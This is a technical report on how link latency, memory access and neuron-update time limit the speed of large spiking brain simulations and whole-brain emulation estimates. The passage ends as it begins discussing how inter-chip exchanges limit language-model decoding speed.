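At 1,000× biological speed, a typical spike between brain regions would have about 10 µs to arrive. Links that fast already exist, but a simulation also has to update its neurons and look up their connections, and either task may take longer than delivering the messages. The best evidence comes from a model of a small patch of cortex, which research groups have competed to run faster since 2018.

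### A square millimetre of cortex

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the model in 2014. It represents the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The neurons form four layers, each with one group that excites other cells and one that inhibits them. The model reduces each neuron to a single voltage and leaves out its branches.

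Earlier models had fewer connections per neuron than real cortex, and Senk and colleagues explain that nobody knew how much this distorted the models' activity. The average neuron in the Potjans–Diesmann model receives 3,880 synapses from neurons within the patch. According to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, that is about half the synapses such a neuron receives, so a model of a larger area needs more neurons but only moderately more synapses per neuron.

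The model is a hard test of communication because its connections are random. Any neuron in a group can connect to any neuron in another, so engineers can't reduce the traffic by putting neighbouring neurons on the same processor.

The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms. Its shortest delay is also 0.1 ms, so the processors have to exchange spikes after every step. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the work of each cycle into four phases:

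1. Update: each processor advances its neurons by one step and notes which of them fired.
2. Collocate: it packs the numbers of those neurons into a message.
3. Communicate: the processors exchange their messages.
4. Deliver: each processor looks up which of its own neurons receive each spike. It adds the strength of each synapse to the input that the target neuron will get once the connection's delay has passed.

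The four phases involve very different amounts of work. The average neuron fires 3.2 times a second, so about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire in a typical step. The processors therefore have little to send, but those 25 spikes reach about 96,000 synapses, whose data may be anywhere in memory. A machine must complete all four phases in 100 µs to run in real time, or in 1 µs to run 100 times faster.

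### From slower than life to 22.7×

A speed record counts only if the simulated neurons behave correctly. Two correct simulations can differ in their individual spikes, because tiny rounding errors soon change which neurons fire and when. Researchers therefore compare statistics, such as how often neurons fire, how irregular their firing is, and how strongly it is correlated between neurons.

The table lists the main results up to 2023 from the review by Senk and colleagues and the 2026 record from Schöfmann and colleagues. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture.

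| Year | Hardware | Time to simulate one second | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 s | 0.05× |
| 2018 | 12 supercomputer nodes | 2.5 s | 0.4× |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 1.8 s | 0.5× |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1 s | 1× |
| 2022 | Two servers with AMD processors | 0.53 s | 1.9× |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, several hundred linked FPGAs | 0.25 s | 4× |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 s | 3.7× |
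| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 linked FPGAs | 0.05 s | 20× |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 0.044 s | 22.7× |

SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, has chips with up to 18 small, low-power processor cores each. Its designers meant it to run brain models at biological speed in steps of 1 ms. The microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 ms, which in 2018 the machine could manage only by running 20 times slower than a brain. In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) reached biological speed on the same kind of chip. They split spike processing among more cores and changed the starting conditions to avoid a burst of firing in the first step.

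The links had not changed, so their latency cannot explain why the first attempt was slow. A message takes 0.44 µs to get from one SpiNNaker chip to the next, according to a comparison in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026). It could make more than 200 such hops within one step at biological speed, but only two at 100× that speed. According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), the only limit on the size of the successor machine's grid of chips is the longest latency engineers can accept.

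### What takes up the time in each step

neuroAIx, built at RWTH Aachen University, offers the clearest measurements of what each part of the work costs. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, arranged its 35 FPGA boards in a grid of seven by five. Cables join each board to all the others in its row and column, so a message can reach any board in two hops. The boards don't wait for a signal from a central controller before starting the next step. Each one tells the boards it has cables to when it has sent all its spikes. The boards repeat this exchange once per step, because some spikes need a second hop.

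The team ran the full model and a 77-neuron version. Converting both speed-ups into time per step shows how much delay the links add.

| Test | Speed-up | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 77 neurons on one board | 124× | 0.8 µs |
| 77 neurons on 35 boards | 34× | 3.0 µs |
| 77,169 neurons on 35 boards | 20× | 4.9 µs |

Spreading the tiny network over 35 boards added about 2.2 µs to each step, while making the network a thousand times larger added only 2 µs. In a separate test with no spikes, synchronising 25 boards took 2.1 µs. Communication therefore accounts for over 40% of the full model's step. Even if computing and memory access took no time, these links would limit neuroAIx to about 46× real time.

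Updating the extra neurons takes about 1.2 µs of the other 2 µs. Handling spikes and fetching connections from memory take the remaining time, which is less than 1 µs partly because the 35 boards fetch connections in parallel. Kauth and colleagues found that memory access limited the speed of larger networks on one or a few boards, and that adding boards in those cases made the simulation faster.

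Memory access usually takes more time on ordinary processors and GPUs. In principle, an A100 GPU can read data fast enough to run the simulation at 100 times real time. If each synapse takes 7 bytes, as in Schöfmann and colleagues' program, the simulation at that speed would read about 670 gigabytes a second, a third of what the A100's memory can supply. But the data for each spike's synapses is stored in a different place, and a processor waits 100 ns or more for the first byte from each one. Kauth and colleagues concluded that memory with higher bandwidth would not help their machine, because the latency of these scattered reads mattered more.

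neuroAIx sends each spike to every board, and every board has to read its own share of that neuron's connections. Adding boards therefore makes each read shorter, but no board has fewer reads to make. On 35 boards, a neuron has only about 110 of its 3,880 synapses on each board, so a board spends much of its reading time waiting for a small amount of data to arrive.

Graphcore's chips avoid this wait. Each has 1,472 cores, and every core has its own 624 kilobytes of memory, which it can read in six clock cycles, or about 3 ns. Schöfmann and colleagues treat the 5,888 cores of four chips as a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. Each row handles spikes from 1/16 of the neurons, and each column handles the input to 1/368 of them. A spike therefore goes to only one core in each column, which holds about ten of the sending neuron's synapses on average. The 16 cores of a column then add up their results.

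Delivering spikes is still the slowest phase on these chips, while updating neurons is the fastest. The cores must add synapse strengths one at a time because the targets are scattered. They must also wait for one another after each operation, so the busiest core determines the pace. Each core runs six threads (streams of instructions). Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that a thread handles 2.7 synapses in an average step, but the busiest thread handles about 18. Dividing the synapses more evenly among threads would therefore speed up the simulation without any change to the links.

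Links matter more as the number of chips grows. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the best speed-up fell from 22.7× to 15.6×, as each step took 6.4 µs instead of 4.4 µs. Halving the neurons per core saved little time because updating them was already quick, and messages now had to pass between more chips. The model needed at least four chips to fit in memory. A model with more complicated neurons might still gain from extra chips, because computation would take up more of each step.

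Of the two fastest machines, neuroAIx spends the most time on its links, while the four Graphcore chips spend the most time delivering spikes within each chip. Neither machine could reach 100× just by adding more of the same hardware, because communication takes longer as the machine grows.

### What 100× would require

Senk and colleagues compare the 1 µs step of a simulation running 100 times faster than real time with the latency of InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. An older InfiniBand link takes 5 µs to deliver a message, which is too slow. A modern one takes about 0.5 µs, which leaves about half of the step for everything else.

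GPUs have a further delay, even when there are no links. A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, each a piece of code that many cores execute together. Launching a kernel took at least 2.5 µs on the Nvidia system that Senk and colleagues cite. GeNN, the program behind the best GPU results, launches four kernels per step, so the launches alone take at least 10 µs per step.

The table shows the highest speed-up that each delay would allow if it were the only thing taking time.

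| Delay in each 0.1 ms step | Length | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPU kernel launches | 10 µs | 10× |
| One message over older InfiniBand | 5 µs | 20× |
| Communication among neuroAIx's 35 boards | 2.2 µs | 46× |
| One message over modern InfiniBand | 0.5 µs | 200× |
| One hop between SpiNNaker chips | 0.44 µs | 230× |

Senk and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about special-purpose hardware. They plotted each system's speed against its chip's transistor size. If the trend for SpiNNaker and the FPGA machines continues, newer chips could reach 100×, provided engineers also find a suitable way to connect them. That is a demanding condition, because smaller transistors don't reduce a cable's latency. Progress has also slowed. The record rose from about 0.5× to 20× between 2018 and 2023, but by only another 11% in the next three years.

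Kauth and colleagues (2020) designed the interconnect for a much larger machine, which would simulate a billion neurons at 100× biological speed. Each of its million nodes would simulate 1,000 neurons, from a square of cortex about 0.11 mm wide. They assumed that the fastest spikes travel at 60 metres per second, so a spike could cross 6 mm of cortex, or 53 nodes, in one 0.1 ms time step. At 100× speed, the machine would have 1 µs to complete that step. If cables joined only neighbouring nodes, a message would have to make 53 hops in that time, at less than 20 ns per hop, which they considered infeasible.

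The proposed solution adds cables that skip over nodes. In the best layout, each node has cables in eight directions to the nodes 1, 3, 11 and 31 places away. A message that makes two hops per step can then keep up with even the fastest spikes.

Bandwidth was the other obstacle, because sending every spike to every node would require each node to handle 128 terabits a second. In the new design, a spike goes first to widely spaced nodes over the longer cables, and each of these passes it on only to nearby nodes that need it. A separate broadcast covers everything within 1.5 mm of the neuron that fired. Together, these reduce the traffic to 2.3 terabits a second per node.

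Kauth and colleagues tested the design in a detailed simulation that reserved half of each microsecond for computing. The design reached 100× with a latency of 100 ns per hop if each cable carried 92.5 gigabits a second. With 50% more bandwidth, it could reach the same speed at 200 ns per hop, a latency that seemed achievable because they had measured 140 ns on a real link between FPGA boards.

neuroAIx, which the same group later built with that type of board, suggests that a complete system is slower. Synchronising just two boards took about 800 ns. The machine encodes its data in a way that had raised the latency to 540 ns in the earlier tests, and it also checks every message for errors. Two hops at 800 ns would take 1.6 µs, longer than the entire step at 100×.

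However, the assumed speed of 60 metres per second is more than twice that of the fastest cortical axons anyone had recorded in monkeys. At the median speed measured in patients, 3.9 metres per second, a spike passes only three or four nodes per step. Even with half the step reserved for computing, a grid without long cables would then have about 150 ns per hop. Only a small number of fast fibres need the long cables, but those fibres may matter most for quick responses.

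### Is the 0.1 ms delay biology or convention?

These link limits all assume that processors exchange spikes every 0.1 ms. If processors could exchange them every 1 ms, each link limit would be ten times higher.

The model's time step and its minimum delay are both 0.1 ms, but only the minimum delay determines how often processors must exchange spikes.

The 2018 SpiNNaker study showed that the model's activity is accurate with time steps of 0.1 ms but not with the 1 ms steps the machine was built for. Kauth and colleagues say that 1 ms steps were once common, and that modellers moved to 0.1 ms to represent the short delays of local axons.

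The evidence for a minimum delay of 0.1 ms is weaker. The model's delays follow a bell curve cut off at 0.1 ms, so that minimum is mostly a modelling convention. Given the synaptic delay in a real cortex, a minimum of 0.3 to 0.5 ms would probably be more realistic, except at gap junctions.

A longer minimum delay would help some machines more than others. With a minimum of 0.5 ms, neuroAIx could synchronise once every five steps. If the rest of its work took as long as before, an average step would take about 3.2 µs, and the simulation would run at about 31× real time. The four Graphcore chips would gain less, because they spend most of their time delivering spikes. At 100× real time, any machine would have 5 µs between exchanges, and a modern InfiniBand message would take a tenth of that.

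The model would probably still pass the usual accuracy tests. Senk and colleagues report that its correlations stay the same even when every synapse in a group is given the group's average strength. But passing tests that don't detect such a large change is weak evidence that an emulation could tolerate altered delays.

### Analogue circuits at 10,000×

In the BrainScaleS machines, each simulated neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage imitates a biological neuron's membrane voltage and changes continuously rather than in time steps. The circuits are so small that they store very little charge, so their voltages change much faster than a biological neuron's. In the first generation of the hardware, they change about 10,000 times faster, according to *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (2014). All the circuits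 work at once, so a larger network runs as fast as a small one, as long as it fits on the hardware.

The first-generation machine, BrainScaleS-1, uses a whole silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. Its 384 chips, which manufacturers would normally cut apart, stay together and communicate through wiring on the wafer's surface. This makes the connections short but limits the size of the network. The wafer has about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapse circuits, and the full microcircuit has seven times as many synapses. Engineers also have to combine several neuron circuits to make one neuron with thousands of inputs, and the wiring can't provide every connection a model needs.

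In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) therefore ran a reduced version with 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. It had a tenth of the original's neurons but less than 1% of its synapses, or about 310 per neuron instead of 3,880. To compensate, they strengthened each synapse. They also replaced the input from the rest of the brain with a constant current. At 10,000×, the wafer simulated more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes. Its neurons fired at rates similar to those in an ordinary simulation of the same reduced model.

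The wafer is about 440 times faster than the four Graphcore chips, but it runs a much smaller network. Synaptic events per second are a better comparison. The wafer handled 162 billion, roughly seven times the Graphcore chips' 22 billion or so. That is still impressive for manufacturing technology that dates from 1999.

Communication with the outside world cancels much of the speed advantage in short experiments. Changing the network's settings and then running 10 seconds of biological time together took about 10 seconds, no faster than a brain. In tests with a second network, Schmidt and colleagues recorded the spikes of only 30 neurons, because the links off the wafer could not carry all the spikes when neurons fired rapidly.

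### How a slow link becomes a longer delay

Analogue neurons keep running while a message is on its way, so any link latency becomes part of the model:

delay in the model = link latency × speed-up

A latency of 1 µs acts like a delay of 1 ms at 1,000× and 10 ms at 10,000×. Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* that even one 8 ns clock tick in the FPGAs around the BrainScaleS-1 wafer corresponds to 0.08 ms of simulated time. Each spike that leaves the wafer carries a timestamp, so the system can hold it back to imitate a longer connection but can't make it arrive sooner. Users can't set the delays for connections within the wafer, and *Characterization and Compensation* lists this among the three main causes of distortion.

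A delay of 10 ms is close to the median for connections between regions of the human brain. Two wafers with a 1 µs link could therefore represent two typical regions at 10,000×, though spikes on connections with shorter delays would arrive late. If the wafers split a single patch of cortex, every spike that crossed between them would arrive too late, because the longest delays in the Potjans–Diesmann model are about 6 ms. In 2021, *BrainScaleS Large Scale Spike Communication using Extoll* listed the full microcircuit among the first networks its team planned to run on several wafers. Four years later, Senk and colleagues reported only the reduced version.

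BrainScaleS-2 runs at 1,000×, so a given latency takes up a tenth as much model time as it did in the first generation. But each chip has only 512 neuron circuits and about 131,000 synapses, and almost any interesting network needs several chips. Thommes, Bordukat and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstrating BrainScaleS-2 Inter-Chip Pulse-Communication using EXTOLL*, linked two chips through EXTOLL, a network technology for supercomputers. A spike took about 8 µs to travel between them, which is 8 ms in model time. Signals in their test network flowed only from the first chip to the second, so the delay made the response later but did not disrupt any two-way exchange.

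Ilmberger and Schemmel reduced the latency to about 1 µs by designing their own connections between the FPGAs that control the chips. Signals spend only about 5 ns of this travelling along the circuit boards between those FPGAs. Sending and receiving over the two links takes 0.3 µs, and most of the rest goes on routing the spikes, passing them between circuits with different clocks, and moving them on and off the neuron chips. They measured this with regular trains of spikes between four chips, so the test doesn't show how the connections would perform in a network with signals in both directions. They expect a machine with 120 chips to add about 0.4 µs. It would have 61,000 neuron circuits but only a twentieth as many synapses as the microcircuit.

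Heinemann and Schemmel want to remove the FPGAs from the spikes' path. Their design places a small routing chip beside each neuron chip and connects the routers in a grid. In a computer simulation, one hop took 16 ns, including an assumed 4 ns on the link. At 1,000× speed, each hop adds 0.016 ms to the model's delay. The routers don't resend damaged spikes, and the designers accept that some spikes may get lost when traffic is heavy, because a late spike could be as harmful as a missing one.

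Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the full microcircuit would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips. In a 50 by 50 grid, a spike would make about 33 hops on average and 98 from corner to corner. At 16 ns per hop, this would add 0.5 ms and 1.6 ms, in the model's time, to the delays between neurons. Neurons connected with shorter delays would have to be placed closer together, which is difficult in a randomly connected network. A working router would also be slower than the simulated one, which sent every spike to all its neighbours and had no congestion when the team measured its latency.

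## What happens at the scale of a whole brain

The fastest simulation of a square millimetre of cortex runs on four chips. The human cortex covers about 250,000 square millimetres, so simulating all of it at four chips per square millimetre would take about a million chips, and the rest of the brain would need more. Each chip would have to exchange spikes with a great many others. None of the human-scale simulations with a published speed has run as fast as a real brain.

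### A larger model or a faster one

Extra hardware can make a simulation faster or larger. In strong scaling, researchers divide the same model among more nodes, so each node has less to do and the run finishes sooner. In weak scaling, they enlarge the model in proportion to the machine and test whether the run takes no longer than before, so even a successful result doesn't raise the speed-up.

*A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) gives an example of imperfect weak scaling. Its largest test network had 860 million neurons and 860 billion connections. Simulating a tenth of a second of activity took 667 seconds on 30 servers, about 6,700 times slower than a brain. A network a tenth of the size took 237 seconds on three servers, so the weak-scaling efficiency was 36% (237 ÷ 667).

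In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did much better on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes, with a weak-scaling efficiency of 91% compared with a small model on 144 nodes. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. In a strong-scaling test, it ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes, an efficiency of 94%.

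A model of half a brain shows where this stops working. Its efficiency was 93% when the node count rose from 2,304 to 9,216 but only 71% at 18,432, so the last doubling made the simulation only about 53% faster. Each node finished its computing so quickly that the program could no longer hide the communication behind it. The whole-brain model would have equally little work per node on 36,864 nodes, but LineShine has only 22,680. The whole-brain model's 94% efficiency is therefore weak evidence that a larger machine could run it much faster.

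### Why communication overtakes spike delivery

Pronold and colleagues measured how the run time of the simulator NEST changes as the network grows. On JURECA, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, they ran two processes per node, each a copy of the program with its own share of the network. Each process simulated 125,000 neurons with 11,250 incoming synapses each. From 2 to 512 processes, the time spent delivering spikes to synapses rose 3.9-fold, although the number of synapses per process stayed the same. Beyond 512 processes, delivery fell below half of the total time because communication time kept growing.

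Delivery slows down because a neuron's targets become more scattered. Each process divides its work among 12 threads, so a thread looks after about 117 million synapses. If the whole network has N neurons with random connections and a thread has S synapses, then the number of different neurons that send spikes to that thread is

sources per thread = N × (1 − e^(−S/N))

With two processes, the network has 250,000 neurons, and each has about 470 synapses on a given thread. NEST stores these side by side, so once it has found the first it can read the rest in order. With 512 processes, the network has 64 million neurons, and a spike that reaches the thread has only about two target synapses there. The thread handles as many synapses as before but has to read from far more places in memory.

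This growth ends once nearly every synapse on a thread belongs to a different neuron, because the targets can't become any more scattered. In a very large random network, communication is then the only part of the work that keeps growing. Real brains have many local connections, so a program that kept neighbouring neurons together would find more targets per spike.

Better software has also shifted the bottleneck between communication and spike delivery. According to *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, early versions of NEST sent every spike to every process, and communication took up most of the time. When its developers began sending spikes only to the processes that needed them, delivery became the slowest part. Pronold and colleagues then reorganised delivery so that each thread read only its own spikes, which cut the total time by up to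 40%. In a companion paper, they saved up to 50% by fetching data from memory before the processor needed it. After these improvements, communication again took the most time.

In a NEST simulation of the macaque visual cortex on 128 processes, each process sent an average of only 317 bytes to each of the others per exchange. *Exploiting network topology* compared the simulation with a benchmark that sent the same amount of data and did nothing else. The simulation spent much longer on communication than the benchmark took. Most of the extra time was spent waiting for slow nodes, and exchanging data between regions less often can reduce this waiting.

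### Fewer connections and larger messages

The number of messages is also a problem for large machines. Du, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations*, simulated 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs. When they assigned neurons to GPUs at random, each GPU had to maintain connections with an average of 1,552 others. Many GPUs often sent data to the same GPU at once, which congested its link.

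Du and colleagues first moved neurons that exchange a lot of data onto the same GPU, while keeping the load similar across GPUs. They then introduced two-level routing. GPUs within a group send messages directly to one another, but a message to another group goes first to a "bridge" GPU, which forwards it. If each group has 45 GPUs and each GPU acts as the bridge to one other group, then each GPU needs connections to the 44 others in its own group and the 45 in the other group. That makes 89 connections, close to the measured average of 88.

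The run time fell more than 40,000-fold, from over four and a half hours to less than 0.4 seconds. The number of connections fell only 18-fold, so congestion had probably almost stopped the original version. Du and colleagues say the result meets the brain's real-time requirements, but they don't state how much brain activity the run covered, so its speed relative to a real brain is unknown. When they doubled both the network size and the number of GPUs, the run took between 29% and 80% longer.

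*CerebroSim* has the same problem on a larger scale. LineShine ran 16 processes on each of its 18,432 nodes, almost 295,000 in total, and the average process had spikes to send to about 19,000 others. The average message was 357 bytes, but LineShine's links need messages of several thousand bytes to approach full bandwidth. Sending each message separately would use less than a twentieth of that bandwidth.

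Feng and colleagues therefore arranged the processes in a virtual grid, where each process sends data directly only to processes on the same grid line. In a cube with about 67 processes along each side, every process has about 200 direct contacts and can reach any other within three hops. The 35 boards of neuroAIx use a similar arrangement in two dimensions. Messages with the same next hop travel together as one larger message.

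The program also uses the brain's delays to spread out the traffic. In each time step, it first sends the spikes that must leave immediately. If the network has spare capacity, it then sends spikes that are not due until later steps, and the receiving process holds them until they are due. The average message had almost 76 time steps to arrive, though some had only one. Spreading out the traffic and sending spikes only where they were needed together made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication routines.

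Each forwarding hop adds latency. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 µs for a single hop on LineShine, so three hops take at least 3.2 µs. If the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 ms, a spike that needs three hops and has a one-step delay limits the machine to a speed-up of about 31×, even if computing takes no time. A spike with the average delay would arrive in time at speed-ups of up to about 2,400×.

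### The largest simulations so far

The preprint *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) applies two-level routing to a whole-brain model built from scans of a person. It divides the brain into small blocks and places the blocks that exchange the most data on the same GPU. In the version published in 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation ran about 120 times slower than a real brain.

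The table compares this with other large runs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists the speed of the NEST simulation on Japan's K computer, and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* describes the macaque model's run on GPUs.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 s |
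| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 s |
| Du and colleagues | 10 billion | not stated | 2,000 GPUs | not stated |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | about 120 s |
| *CerebroSim* | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not stated |

*CerebroSim* is the largest of these, and Feng and colleagues call it a new performance record for whole-brain simulation. They report how many calculations it did per second but not its real-time factor. The computing took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't state how much brain activity the run simulated. It would have had to simulate about 48 minutes to keep pace with a brain. If it simulated 10 seconds, as the macaque tests in *Exploiting network topology* did, it ran about 290 times slower than a brain.

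*Scalable Construction* estimates that JUPITER, a new German supercomputer, could store a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human cortex has. The largest network that the team simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine. To estimate memory use on larger machines, they had a few GPUs build their share of a bigger network, without building the rest or simulating any activity. The estimate therefore doesn't show how fast the network would run.

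Like the smaller macaque simulations, these runs are too slow to test whether link latency limits speed. Lu and colleagues' simulation takes 12 ms to simulate 0.1 ms of activity, and a 1 µs delay is less than 0.01% of that. Congestion, small messages and waiting for slow nodes add far more time. At 1,000× real time, each 0.1 ms step would have to finish in less than a tenth of the time one hop takes on LineShine.

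### What limits an emulation to five times human speed

An online analysis from 2026 estimates that an emulation of one human brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs and could run at up to about five times human speed. The analyst made the calculations with the help of an AI model and calls them rough. They are based on the more detailed of two reference models in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli and colleagues. In that model, each neuron has five compartments with separate voltages, and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use.

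Updating all 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses every 0.1 ms takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain activity, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 can do 67 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would require about 209,000 GPUs to run in real time. Reading and rewriting every synapse 10,000 times a second would require between 400,000 and a million.

Most of this work is unnecessary, because a typical synapse receives a spike only a few times a second. A program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate how the synapse has changed since the last one. The analyst expects this to reduce the total computing by a factor of 10 to 50. Storing numbers less precisely would also double the speed of the arithmetic. The number of GPUs then depends on the memory needed to store the synapses. They take up about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes) and an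 H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 40,000 GPUs. The central estimate of 20,000 assumes that the emulation can do without many of its weakest synapses.

With 20,000 GPUs, each GPU has 4.3 million neurons to update. Unlike synapses, neurons must be updated at every step, which takes about 11 µs. At five times human speed, each 0.1 ms step must run in 20 µs, leaving 9 µs for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, the step must run in 10 µs, which is too short even to update the neurons. The 5× limit therefore comes from neuron update time, on a machine whose size depends on memory. The analyst expects the links to rule out faster speeds only beyond about 100×, where a step would be shorter than a single exchange over the network.

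The analyst's figures for memory traffic suggest a lower speed limit. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each spike moves 64 bytes, 170 trillion synapses require about 11 petabytes a second at human speed. The central estimate's smaller set of synapses would need about 6. In theory, 20,000 GPUs can read 60 petabytes a second, but the analyst expects them to achieve only 10% to 30% of that because the data is scattered around memory. That is enough to run the smaller set at between 1 and 3 times human speed.

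The table shows the highest speed-up that each task would allow on its own.

| Task in each 0.1 ms step | 20,000 GPUs | 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Updating neurons | 9× | 90× |
| Reading and rewriting synapses | 1× to 3× | 10× to 30× |
| One message over three 1.07 µs hops | 31× | 31× |

The 5× limit comes from what the analyst thinks one emulation should cost, and the second column shows that higher speeds are possible. At $2 per GPU-hour, 20,000 GPUs cost $40,000 an hour. Ten times as many would cost $400,000 an hour and could store each synapse several times over, but each GPU would have a tenth of the work. The links would then begin to matter about as much as memory. A larger machine might also need more hops, which would lower the last figure.

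Keeping all connections with delays under 1 ms inside a node would raise the speed limit set by the links to about 310×. Memory would then limit the speed until the machine had millions of GPUs. All these figures are uncertain, partly because nobody has published tests of this kind of program on tens of thousands of GPUs. The analyst guesses that delivering spikes between GPUs could slow the work on synapses by another factor of two to five.

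### What the simulations leave out

The published speeds are for much simpler models than an emulation would need. *CerebroSim* gives each neuron a single voltage, and each node simulates about 4.7 million neurons. A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used neurons with detailed branches and electrical properties. Feng and colleagues report that it had 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes, or about 62 per node. The two machines have different processors, and the teams had different aims, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much more computation the detail requires. The analyst estimates that a neuron with several compartments takes about 100 times as much computation as one with a single voltage.

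Human-scale simulations also have too few synapses. Lu and colleagues' model has about 560 per neuron and *CerebroSim* has about 1,160. Zanichelli and colleagues' reference model has 170 trillion synapses, or almost 2,000 per neuron. If run time grew in proportion to the number of synapses, including the full number would make Lu and colleagues' simulation about 430 times slower than a brain, instead of 120 times.

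The synapses in *CerebroSim* never change in strength, so the simulated brain can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought too little was known about how it works across the whole brain. Pronold and colleagues also used fixed synapses, to measure spike delivery separately from learning. Even the detailed model behind the 5× estimate originally included only brief changes in synaptic strength. The analyst expects that simulating lasting changes would double the computing and memory needed for each synapse, and perhaps increase the computing fivefold if the model has to track calcium levels closely.

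Fixed synapses also save memory. *CerebroSim* doesn't have to store each connection, because it can recreate the same random connections from the same starting number whenever a neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation couldn't save memory this way, because it has to reproduce a particular person's connections and record how they change. At 32 bytes per synapse, 170 trillion synapses need 5.4 petabytes. The LineShine nodes that ran *CerebroSim* have about 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, but only 1.2 petabytes of it is the fast kind that the program uses to speed up spike delivery.

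These omissions make the simulations faster, but they also make links look more important than they would be in a detailed emulation. Extra compartments add computation within a node, and most changes to a synapse depend on the two neurons it joins and the chemicals around them, so neither adds many spikes to the traffic between nodes. A detailed emulation would therefore need far more processors before its links became the main limit. A brain-like machine that isn't meant to copy a person can use simple neurons with fixed connections, and its links would become the main limit much sooner.

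## Language models: how links between chips limit the speed of one train of thought

In a detailed brain emulation, each processor has so much computing to do that slow links hardly matter at first. Slow links matter more for language models, because their arithmetic is simple and their connection strengths stay fixed while they write. Producing text for one user also occupies only a small part of a chip's arithmetic units. In several recent measurements, communication between chips took 10% to 40% of the time needed to write each token.

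### Why each token has to wait

A language model writes by decoding. It uses the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so it can't start on a token until it has picked the one before.

The layers also have to run in order. Each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers that represents the current token, transforms it, and passes the result to the next layer. A 100-layer model that writes a 1,000-token answer must therefore run 100,000 layer computations one after another.

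Reading is much easier to speed up than writing, because all the tokens of a question are available from the start and the model can process them together in each layer. The same is true of training texts. The serial limit applies to the text the model writes, including the long chains of reasoning that many models now produce before they answer.

### Splitting a layer over several chips

A GPU has to reread an artificial network's weights (its connection strengths) from memory for every token. An H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes a second, so a single chip would take 30 ms to read 100 gigabytes of weights.

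To make a model generate one text faster, engineers divide every layer among several chips, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. This is called tensor parallelism. Suppose one number in a layer's output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 5. One chip holds the weight 3 and calculates 6, and another holds the weight 4 and calculates 20. Neither chip has the answer, 26, until they add their results. The chips must do this for thousands of numbers at once, in an exchange called an all-reduce.

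A typical layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. Each part leaves the chips with partial sums, which they must exchange to get the totals the next part needs. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which describes a program for predicting the speed of language models, therefore counts two exchanges per layer.

The messages are small. A list of 8,192 two-byte numbers is 16 kilobytes, which an H100's links can send in less than 0.04 µs at 450 gigabytes a second. The whole exchange takes several microseconds, so nearly all of that time is latency. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, bandwidth becomes the main limit only for messages above about 10 megabytes.

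### The time per token

If the chips did everything in turn, the time would be a simple sum:

time per token = weight-reading time + arithmetic time + (layers × exchanges per layer × latency per exchange)

In practice, a chip can read some weights while it calculates with others. Only the slower of those two tasks then counts:

time per token = the longer of (weight-reading time, arithmetic time) + (layers × exchanges per layer × latency per exchange)

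For a model with 100 layers and 100 billion one-byte weights, a single H100 would need 30 ms per token to read the weights, if it had enough memory to hold them, but only about 0.2 ms for the arithmetic. Reading takes longer than arithmetic however many chips share the work. If the chips exchange data twice per layer, each token also needs 200 exchanges, which take 1 ms in total at 5 µs each, or 0.1 ms at 0.5 µs each.

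| Chips | Weight-reading time | Tokens per second, 5 µs exchanges | Tokens per second, 0.5 µs exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
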